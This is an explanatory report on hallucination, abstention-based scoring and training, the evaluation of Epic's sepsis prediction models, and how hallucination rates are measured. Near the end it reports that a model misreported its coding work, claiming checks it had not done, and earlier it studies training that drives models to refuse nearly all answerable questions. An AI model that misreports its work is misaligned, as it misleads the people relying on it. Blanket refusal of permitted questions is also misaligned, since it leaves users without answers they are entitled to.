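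| Model | Correct, scoring not stated | Wrong, scoring not stated | Score, no penalty stated as the rule | Score, penalty of 1 stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

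When the questions don't mention scoring, the safeguard removes between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers but lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions state the scoring rules, the safeguard raises every score.

The gains with no penalty need some care, because the safeguard works differently there. Since abstaining can't pay, the model instead picks the better of its two answers, so those gains show only that a second attempt helps a little. A hidden penalty of 1 also favours the safeguard for all four models. It is mainly the penalty that reverses the incentive, and stating it makes the test fairer to cautious models. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was correct on 37% of questions when it had no instructions about scoring and on 46% when told to guess, which reduced its gap with GPT-5 from 12 points to 4. (The experiment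 used default settings and wasn't designed to rank the models.)

Telling a model the penalty doesn't ensure that it abstains often enough. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by refusing every question. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that fewer than 90% of the answers the model gave were correct, even though its instructions made answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence.

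### Rewarding abstention during training

Developers can build the same penalty into reinforcement learning by giving a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ (lambda) for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability q of being correct, its expected reward is q − λ(1 − q), which is higher than the reward for abstaining when q exceeds λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with λ = 9 it is 90%.

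A model trained with one value of λ learns one threshold. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) tried to train a single model that follows whatever threshold the user writes in the prompt. If the user asks for 80%, at least 80% of the answers the model gives should be correct. An earlier attempt, Explicit Risk Thresholding, used the right rewards, but its models behaved almost identically at every threshold.

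He and colleagues trace that failure to how GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, adjusts rewards. GRPO samples several responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation (a measure of spread). Suppose six of eight responses are correct and two are wrong. Each wrong response gets an adjusted score of −1.73 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because the spread grows in proportion to the gap between the two rewards. The size of the penalty affects the adjusted scores only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and refusals, and such groups were rare.

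Their method, RLEC, keeps the subtraction but drops the division, so the adjusted scores in this example become −1.5 and −7.5. The penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 100%, so without the division, a few questions with high targets can dominate training. RLEC therefore gradually shrinks all the rewards for high targets during training. At a target of 90%, the rewards go from +1 and −9 to +0.1 and −0.9. Their ratio is unchanged, so the threshold stays at 90%.

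He and colleagues trained two open models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions, then tested them on eight benchmarks. As the target accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller model's average abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. Training the model to abstain caused little loss of knowledge. When required to answer every question, it averaged 46.6% correct across the benchmarks, compared with 47.1% for a version trained with the ordinary binary reward.

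Obscure facts remained a serious weakness. On SimpleQA-Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, the larger model's accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 37 percentage points. The ten targets ranged from 0% to 90%, so a model that was always wrong would have fallen short by only 45 points. RLEC made the model decline more of these questions and improved its penalised score from −0.31 to −0.13, but declining every question would have scored 0. He and colleagues suggest that confidence control can help less when a model lacks knowledge than when it faces hard mathematics. The singleton-rate theorem also predicts errors on obscure facts like these. If this pattern holds more widely, a 90% target written into a prompt would be least reliable for questions about rare drugs or unfamiliar patients.

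### When a model learns to refuse everything

An error penalty can also train a model to stop answering questions it gets right. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows this in theory and in experiments. It can happen when three conditions hold: answering every question would lose points on average, the model chooses between answering and abstaining as a separate action, and the same parameters govern that choice for all questions. Penalties on hard questions then make the model less likely to answer easy ones too. If each question had its own parameter, the model would learn the correct threshold for answering.

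The model can then get stuck declining nearly every question. If p is its probability of answering, the training signal that adjusts this choice is multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.001 when p is 0.1%. When p is that small, the model gets almost no signal that some of its answers would be correct. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues prove that the same factor multiplies this pull, so it also weakens as p approaches zero.

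They tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using short trivia questions and a training mixture designed to make answering every question a losing strategy. On 500 questions that the model could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from nearly 100% to under 1% within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run that removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, the model kept answering. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also mostly stopped answering within ten steps, and it began answering again only after more than 6,000.

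A developer could easily miss the collapse, because the average reward rises from below zero towards zero as the model stops making mistakes. To detect it, the developer has to track how often the model answers questions it can solve.

Che and colleagues find a second problem with the division in GRPO. When one response in a group of 16 is an answer and the rest are refusals, the answer's adjusted score is about +3.9 if it is correct and −3.9 if it is wrong, whatever penalty λ the developer chose. The effective penalty is therefore 1, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. A developer who set λ to 4.5, for a threshold of 82%, would still train the model to answer questions on which it is only 60% confident.

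One remedy is to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1, and software withholds low-confidence answers only once the model is in use. The reward is 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a bonus for being correct. Without the bonus, a model could earn full marks by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. During training, the share of questions the small model answered after filtering rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The confidence came from a separate readout of the model's internal state, so the experiment doesn't show that confidence expressed in words would work as well.

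Rewarding abstention doesn't always cause this collapse. Che and colleagues note that two other methods, TruthRL and TIAR, reduced hallucination without runaway refusal. Both used λ = 1, and their training data may have contained enough answerable questions that answering everything scored better than abstaining. RLEC also treats abstention as an action and didn't collapse. A likely reason is that its training included many low targets, which favour answering even when the model is unsure, though neither team tested this explanation. He and colleagues also compared RLEC with RLCR, an earlier method that trains models to report their confidence, much as Che and colleagues recommend. RLEC came closer to its targets at both 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. Its penalised score was higher than RLCR's at 30 billion but lower at 4 billion, so it is too early to say which approach is better.

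### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

Models should also abstain when a question has no definite answer. AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al., 2025) combines 20 datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions, including questions with missing context, false premises or unknown answers. Kirichenko and colleagues found that fine-tuning for reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average, even in subjects the reasoning models were trained on. Ravikumar points out that this average comes from only two pairs of models, so it is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

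A broader comparison found a similar effect. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models from six families on AbstentionBench and on school mathematics problems with one necessary number removed. The prompt warned that information might be missing and asked the models to abstain if it was. Even so, all the reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering. In six pairs of models, this gap was larger for the reasoning versions than for the ordinary assistant versions. As a group, the assistant versions abstained better than they answered.

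The reasoning models often had the information they needed to abstain. They typically identified what was missing within the first quarter of their written reasoning, then continued reasoning. In a small accompanying study, people recognised unanswerable questions more accurately than the models did and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained several smaller reasoning models with a reward that penalises further reasoning once the model has worked out whether something essential is missing. The models' abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average and their written reasoning became 44% shorter, while they kept their ability to answer. This suggests that the damage comes from what reasoning training rewards, and that developers can undo at least some of it. But the training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, so the gain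 may be smaller on unfamiliar material.

Good performance on these questions may not carry over to questions about facts a model has never learned. One problem in *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) asks for x² + y but never defines y, which a careful reader can notice from the question alone. But a question about an obscure person's birthday is complete, and the model just doesn't know the answer.

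The reward that Liang and colleagues use illustrates the difference. On an unanswerable question, their model gets 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly naming what is missing. On an answerable question, it gets 1 for the right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". This discourages needless refusals, but it means a wild guess scores higher than an honest refusal whenever the question has an answer. The reward teaches a model to recognise faulty questions but could also teach it to bluff about facts it doesn't know.

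### What a refusal costs

One objection to abstention is that a model that abstains too often is useless. How much usefulness is lost depends on how many of the withheld answers would have been right. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini gave up about one correct answer for every ten wrong ones it avoided, which is a good trade for almost any use. The consistency check was less selective, since about a third of the Gemini 3 Pro answers it withheld would have been right. Someone who can check each suggestion quickly might prefer to see them.

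A further objection is that no single threshold suits two different uses. The penalty formula treats a refusal as worth nothing, but in practice a refusal has its own consequences. If a correct answer is worth B, a wrong one costs C and a refusal is worth A, answering pays when

q > (A + C)/(B + C)

Suppose B is 1 and C is 9 for a question about a drug dose. If a refusal has no consequences, A is 0 and the threshold is 90%. If a pharmacist can answer within a minute, A might be 0.5, and the threshold rises to 95%. If nobody else is available and the delay would harm the patient, A might be −4, and the threshold falls to 50%. These values are invented, but they show that the right threshold can change within one hospital, even for the same question.

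This argument is strong against training one fixed penalty into a general assistant, but weaker against stated thresholds, because a hospital could set one value for drafting letters and another for doses. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, so tests that include one are less realistic than ordinary questions. Someone also has to choose the value, and the models scored below zero at high penalties, which shows that a model may not meet the threshold it is given. A hospital would need to measure accuracy at its chosen threshold on its own questions, or add an external detector.

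Besides answering in full or refusing, a model can give the part of an answer it has high confidence in, or request missing information. If a doctor asks for a dose that depends on kidney function and the record has no recent kidney test, a reply that names the missing test is more useful than "I don't know", because the doctor can order it.

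## Why do predictive models that score well in testing fail in use?

A classifier, risk score or forecast can do well in testing and still give mostly false alarms on a hospital ward, or miss most of the patients it should find, even though it doesn't invent statements. Some of these failures follow from arithmetic alone and affect even a model that works exactly as its developers intended.

### Rare events

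The rarer a condition is, the smaller the share of alarms that are correct. Suppose a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity is used on 10,000 people, 100 of whom (1%) have the condition. It gives 90 true alarms and 495 false ones, so about 15% are correct. If only 0.1% of people have the condition, there are 9 true alarms and about 500 false ones, and under 2% are correct.

The odds that an alarm is correct equal the odds of the condition beforehand multiplied by sensitivity/(1 − specificity). With 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, that multiplier is 0.90/0.05, or 18. At 0.1% prevalence, the odds beforehand are 1 to 999, so the multiplier would have to be 999 for half the alarms to be correct. With sensitivity still at 90%, that requires a specificity of 99.91%. Raising sensitivity to 100% instead would barely help, because the multiplier would rise only from 18 to 20.

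Epic Systems, whose medical-record software covers more than half of US hospital beds, supplies a model for detecting sepsis in children. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes a study of 166,943 emergency visits in New York, of which 189 involved sepsis. The model caught 36% of those cases, and 3% of its alarms were correct. Its negative predictive value (the share of patients without an alarm who don't have sepsis) was 99%, but sepsis was so rare that software that never raised an alarm would have scored 99.9%.

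Overall accuracy misleads in the same way. *External Validation of Epic* (2026) tests another of the company's models on about 705,000 patients. The model predicts opioid use disorder or overdose within a year, and only 2,362 of the patients (0.3%) had either. It identified 185 of them and falsely flagged 2,480 other patients. Its predictions were correct for 99.3% of all patients, but a model that flagged nobody would have been correct for 99.7%.

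The opioid model did very well on a more common measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case than to a randomly chosen non-case. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The model scored 0.815, which the evaluation rates as excellent. Neither the rarity of the condition nor the alarm threshold affects the AUROC, so it is useful for comparing models but a poor guide to how many alarms will be worth answering.

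### Acting on a probability

Whether 15% correct alarms is good enough depends on what the errors cost. Let M be the cost of a missed case and F the cost of a false alarm. If a patient's probability of having the condition is p, doing nothing costs pM on average and acting costs (1 − p)F. Acting is cheaper when

p > F/(F + M)

If a false alarm does one unit of harm and a miss does 20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. At 1% prevalence, the test above is well worth using, because it reduces total harm from 2,000 units (100 missed cases) to 695 (10 missed cases and 495 false alarms). At 0.1% prevalence, it raises total harm from 200 units to about 520, and the hospital would do better not to use it. Both calculations assume that every true alarm leads to effective treatment and that staff take alarms just as seriously after hundreds of false ones.

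Cross-entropy loss does not weight errors by their consequences. It averages over all patients, so a model can lower it by improving predictions in ways that change nobody's treatment. In the invented example below, 1,000 patients fall into four groups, and each model can separate some of the groups but not others.

| | True risk | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 patients | 1% | 1% | 2% |
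| 100 patients | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| 50 patients | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| 50 patients | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Average loss | | 0.147 | 0.138 |
| Cases missed when acting above 5% | | 8 | 18 |
| False alarms | | 140 | 50 |
| Total cost | | 300 | 410 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, but a developer who compared their losses would choose Model B. It has the lower loss because it separates patients at 20% risk from patients at 80%, but a doctor who acts above 5% would treat both groups anyway. Model A is more useful to this doctor because it separates patients at 1% risk from patients at 10%, and the doctor would treat only the second group.

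If missing a case is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, developers sometimes build this into training by counting each patient who has the condition 20 times in the loss. The best output for a patient with true risk p is then 20p/(20p + 1 − p) instead of p. A patient with a true risk of 1/21 gets an output of 50%, so the right threshold rises from about 5% to 50%. A hospital that didn't know this and kept its 5% threshold would act on patients whose real risk was as low as 0.25%.

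### Scores that are not probabilities

The threshold rule works only if the model's probabilities are calibrated. Suppose a hospital treats only patients whose predicted risk of sepsis is above 5%. If the model predicts a 3% risk for a group of patients and 9% of them develop sepsis, the hospital will have left the whole group untreated.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the current version of Epic's adult sepsis model on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals. The model's scores run from 0 to 100, but a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk. No more than half of the alarms were correct at any threshold. The threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was a score of 9, and about 11% of the patients who reached it had sepsis.

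The average gap between the scores, read as percentages, and the observed rates of sepsis was about 5 percentage points. That was larger than the overall rate of sepsis, which occurred in 2.9% of visits.

A hospital can correct a miscalibrated sepsis score by counting how often its own patients at each score develop sepsis, then replacing the score with that frequency. This barely changes the ranking of patients, so the AUROC stays almost the same.

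Neural networks that sort images or text into classes are often overconfident. Minimising cross-entropy calibrates a model on the data it is fitted to, but a large network can classify every training example correctly and then keep lowering its loss just by making its scores more extreme. For example, if a network with two classes gives 88% to the right class on every training example, its loss is 0.13. Doubling its internal scores raises the 88% to 98% and cuts the loss to 0.02. If the network is equally confident on new cases but right on only 85% of them, the same change raises its loss on those cases from 0.43 to 0.62, because its confidence rises to 98% while its accuracy stays at 85%.

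The model's accuracy is the same before and after the doubling, so testing accuracy alone won't reveal the problem. The usual fix, temperature scaling, divides all the internal scores by one number, which developers choose using data they kept out of training. In this example, dividing by about 2.3 lowers the reported confidence to 85%. The fix works only while new cases resemble the data used to choose that number.

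### When the patients are different

A distribution shift can change the inputs, the rate of the outcome, or the relation between inputs and outcome.

If only the inputs change, as when a hospital begins to admit older patients, a given set of readings still implies the same risk. The model remains accurate for kinds of patient that were common in its training data but is unreliable for the rest. Its test scores can change even where its probabilities are correct. Dutta and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours. Nearly everyone in intensive care has abnormal readings, which makes patients there harder to rank by risk.

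The mix of patients also inflated the model's overall result. Its AUROC was 0.89 across all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. In about two-thirds of all visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Much of the overall score therefore came from distinguishing mildly ill patients from seriously ill ones, which a triage nurse can already do.

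When the outcome rate is the only thing that changes, a simple correction works. Suppose a model built at a hospital where 10% of patients develop sepsis gives a patient a 20% risk (odds of 0.25). At a hospital where 2% do, the odds before looking at any readings are 0.020 instead of 0.111. Multiplying 0.25 by 0.020/0.111 gives odds of 0.046, or a risk of about 4.4%. The same readings would justify treatment at the first hospital but not at the second, where the risk is just below the threshold of 1/21 (about 4.8%). The correction assumes that patients with sepsis have the same distribution of readings at both hospitals, and that patients without sepsis do too.

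Developers cannot make this correction when the relation between the inputs and the outcome changes, so they need new cases with known outcomes. For example, if surgeons start giving antibiotics routinely before operations, an antibiotic order is no longer a sign of infection. Changing the definition of the outcome also changes this relation. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three official definitions of sepsis, and the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94.

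Real hospitals usually differ in several of these ways at once. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that Epic's original adult model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A single hospital can also change gradually in the same ways, which is called drift.

### Shortcuts and underspecification

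A model can also score well through shortcut learning, which means relying on a feature that goes with the right answer in the data but doesn't help the model's users. For example, doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so an antibiotic order is an excellent predictor of sepsis in hospital records. A model that relies on these orders will raise the alarm about patients whose doctors are already treating them. Testing on more records from the same hospital doesn't expose the shortcut, because antibiotic orders predict sepsis in those records too.

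Epic's original sepsis model seems to have had this fault. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when it used only data from before patients received treatment or medical tests. Dutta and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.62 over the whole stay and 0.47 before treatment.

Sometimes the training data don't determine which relation a model learns. Suppose that in a hospital's records, every patient who breathes fast has an antibiotic order, and no other patient does. The risk of sepsis is 50% for patients with both signs and 12% for patients with neither. A model could put all its weight on the breathing, all on the order, or half on each. All three versions give the same probability for every patient in the records, so they have the same loss and score on any test set from that hospital. Which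 version training produces depends on arbitrary details such as the model's random starting values.

At a hospital where doctors order antibiotics later, the three versions give risks of 50%, 12% and 27% for a patient who breathes fast and has no order yet. Machine-learning researchers use the term underspecification for this problem, in which models that fit the same data make different predictions in use. Large models can fit the same data in far more ways than this one can, and a higher score on the usual test doesn't narrow down which way a model has learned. A developer has to test on cases where only one of the two signs is present, or add such cases to the training data.

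The disagreement between the three versions reflects epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. Records of a few hundred patients who breathe fast without an antibiotic order would show which version is closest to the truth. For patients with both signs, all three versions give 50%, and a million more records of the same kind would not change that. Researchers call this uncertainty aleatoric, and only a new measurement, such as another blood test, can reduce it.

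An output of 50% could mean that the model had too little training data or that the patient's tests provide too little information to predict the outcome. A hospital deciding whether to buy more data or more tests needs to know which. Comparing several separately trained models gives a rough indication. Conformal prediction expresses doubt in another way, by giving a set of possible outcomes instead of a single prediction.

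### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic built its original adult sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model calculated a weighted sum of each patient's readings every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

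*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63. With the alarm set at a score of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations. Only 843 of these (12%) were sepsis cases, and the model missed the other 1,709 cases (67%).

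The model classified about 80% of patients correctly, not the 63% that MedCity News (2021) inferred from the 0.63. A system that never raised an alarm would have classified 93% correctly.

Much of the gap between the two AUROCs came from differences in how each side defined sepsis and its timing. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal government's and discarded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. This objection seems right, since an early-warning system should alert clinicians before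 they act.

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic responded by calling the set-up hypothetical and saying that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to assess many patients. A higher threshold would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms, but it would also have missed more than 67% of cases, and changing the threshold does not change the AUROC.

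Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients with sepsis who might otherwise have been missed. The model had flagged them, and they hadn't received antibiotics in time. These patients are the best argument for the system, but the model also raised 6,128 false alarms, or about 33 for each of them. If the other true alarms gave doctors no new information, then by the threshold rule the system was worth using only if a miss does more than 33 times as much harm as a false alarm. Some hospitals might accept that ratio for a disease as deadly as sepsis.

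Two studies suggest that alerts can help patients even when the model behind them ranks patients poorly. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, randomly assigned emergency patients to standard care, with sepsis alerts hidden, or to care in which both doctors and pharmacists saw the alerts. Patients in the second group received antibiotics significantly faster, by almost an hour according to Epic in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. The trial tested the alerts together with the pharmacists' involvement, so it doesn't show how much the model contributed. The other study compared one hospital's patients before and after the hospital introduced alerts and found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis. Dutta and colleagues consider it prone to bias, partly because staff who look harder for sepsis find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if care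 doesn't improve.

### The revised model

*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared. Epic released the model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees and uses the international Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis, and each hospital system can retrain it on local records.

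Some of the same critics worked on the largest evaluation so far. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had retrained the model locally. They set a separate threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% | Correct alarms | Median warning time |
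|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 4.2 hours |

The new model beat the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of its alarms were correct. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, the new model's AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. The old shortcut of relying on clinicians' suspicions therefore explains little of the new model's performance.

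Dutta and colleagues reached the same conclusion at Mass General Brigham, though one of their results fits it less well. When they used only scores from before the first order for a lactate test (a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis), the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. But another measure, which depends on the share of alarms that are correct, rose, so the restricted group probably contained sicker patients who were harder to rank.

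The 60% figure leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals not to use scores from the first hour until a blood count is available, because the early scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. With them included, the model flagged about 42% of cases there in time. A faster blood count would help the excluded patients, but more training records wouldn't.

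A hospital can't copy another hospital's threshold, because the score needed to catch a given share of cases varies between hospitals. Catching 60% of cases takes a threshold of 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory.

The measured accuracy of sepsis alarms depends heavily on what counts as one alarm. If a single correct alert at any time before sepsis counts as a success for the whole stay, 13% to 26% of alarms are correct. But a nurse sees each alert as it arrives and wants to know whether the patient is about to get worse. When Wong and colleagues judged each score by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, only 3% to 5% of the scores above the threshold were correct, or one in every 21 to 35 alerts. If missing a case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, alerts are worth answering only when there are fewer than 21 per case, and none of the four systems clearly meets that standard. However, many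 of these alerts are repeats for the same patient, which a nurse could dismiss quickly.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an even wider gap at three hospitals near Boston. The version of the model that hospitals get before any local retraining had an AUROC of 0.86 per hospital stay and 0.62 per prediction. They argue that the per-stay method overstates a model's performance. For patients who develop sepsis, it takes the highest score from the eight hours beforehand and ignores any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it takes the highest score of the whole stay, but those stays are usually short (a median of under 5 hours, compared with nearly 7 days for patients with sepsis), which leaves little time for a false alarm.

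Tuttle and colleagues' per-prediction AUROC is well below the 0.75 to 0.85 that Wong and colleagues found over 12 hours. The lack of local retraining may be one reason. Another may be that Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission and then averaged the results, so giving higher scores to new arrivals, who are at the greatest risk, did not raise the average.

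The two teams' results also conflict on how to reduce the number of alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing alerts for a time after each one, and found that an eight-hour silence greatly reduced the total. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance, probably because early false alarms silenced the alerts that would have come shortly before sepsis began. Their paper is a preprint and covers one hospital network, but a hospital could easily run the same simulation on its own records before silencing alerts.

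*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined 22 outside evaluations of Epic's tools. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that the average AUROC for sepsis was 0.65, below the range Epic had given. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. The 2026 results support that reply. But by Epic's count, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original sepsis model in August 2025, compared with 95 using the new one. Neither of the two large 2026 evaluations measured whether the new model saves lives.

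## How often do current language models state falsehoods?

Published hallucination rates for recent language models range from under 1% to over 90%. Testers count different things and divide by different totals, so the same model can have a low rate on one test and a high rate on another.

### Wrong answers as a share of what?

Suppose two models each face 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right, gets 30 wrong, and abstains on 10. Model B gets 50 right, gets 10 wrong, and abstains on 40.

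| Wrong answers as a share of | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 30% | 10% |
| answers given | 33% | 17% |
| questions not answered correctly | 75% | 20% |

The SimpleQA results from OpenAI and from Kalai and colleagues use the first of these rates. He and colleagues trained their models to meet accuracy targets calculated over the answers given. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the company Artificial Analysis, defines the hallucination rate on its test of factual recall as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly (wrong answers, partial answers and refusals).

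How models compare depends on whether wrong answers are counted as a share of all questions or only of the questions a model didn't answer correctly. On SimpleQA in February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 looked about equally reliable by the first measure, with wrong answers to 28% and 30% of all questions. They differed much more by the second. When Gemini didn't give the right answer, it nearly always gave a wrong one, while Claude gave a wrong answer about half the time and abstained the rest.

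The rate that Artificial Analysis uses measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of declining to answer, when it doesn't have the right one. It can rise even as the model makes fewer mistakes. If a model goes from 50 right and 25 wrong out of 100 questions to 80 right and 15 wrong, its rate rises from 50% to 75%.

### Questions answered from memory

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as health, law and software engineering. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy and released the rest as version 1.1.

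The table gives results for two leading models on 1 November 2026. Artificial Analysis' page gives Claude's accuracy, Gemini's hallucination rate and both models' net scores. The other figures can be calculated from these.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
| Partial answer or refusal | about 10% | about 37% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
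| Hallucination rate | about 70% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gives more correct answers than any other model on the list, but it also has a hallucination rate of about 70%. Whether it scores higher than the other model depends on the penalty for mistakes. If a right answer earns 1 point, Claude scores higher only when a wrong answer loses less than about half a point.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the second-highest net score, at 48. It answered at most 66% of the questions correctly, so it answered at most about 18% incorrectly. GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score (44) on the older version of the test in early September. By the same reasoning, it answered at most about 21% of those questions incorrectly.

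Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, at 4%, but its net score wasn't among the top three, so it answered no more than about half of the questions correctly. A model of little use can also have a low rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the page for the older version, shows a 1% rate in September for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer.

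Models sometimes do well on a public test because its questions have leaked into their training data. Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private to check for this. Across 86 models, net scores on the private and public questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points, so leaked questions probably don't explain the results.

### What developers report

OpenAI's launch post of 3 September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark probably covers only a model's claims about its own capabilities, not all its factual claims. OpenAI lists the figure under alignment and describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation", which tests for misleading claims about what the model can do. It also says that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe its capabilities,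 which fits the two percentages.

The published figure also changed twice. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post and found that Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2% within hours, then back to 4.2%, while Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs and set-ups. That variation is about as large as Astra's whole rate. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that OpenAI hadn't even published the number of test items.

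OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a separate test of ordinary factual errors, in which OpenAI reran conversations where ChatGPT users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged mistake. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually likely to produce errors, so the results do not show how often the models make errors in everyday use.

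OpenAI also tested whether its models make false statements about their own work. In coding tasks chosen to provoke such statements, Sol misreported what it had done about four times as often as Astra, for example by claiming to have verified something when it hadn't. When the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this in its final message about ten times as often as Astra. These errors matter in safety-critical work because a person who is told that a model has checked a dose may not check it again.

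Some developers publish only relative improvements. According to *Public evidence library*, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about medicine, law and finance. A hospital would also need to know the actual rates, because that reduction could be a fall from 20% to 9.5% or from 1% to about 0.5%.

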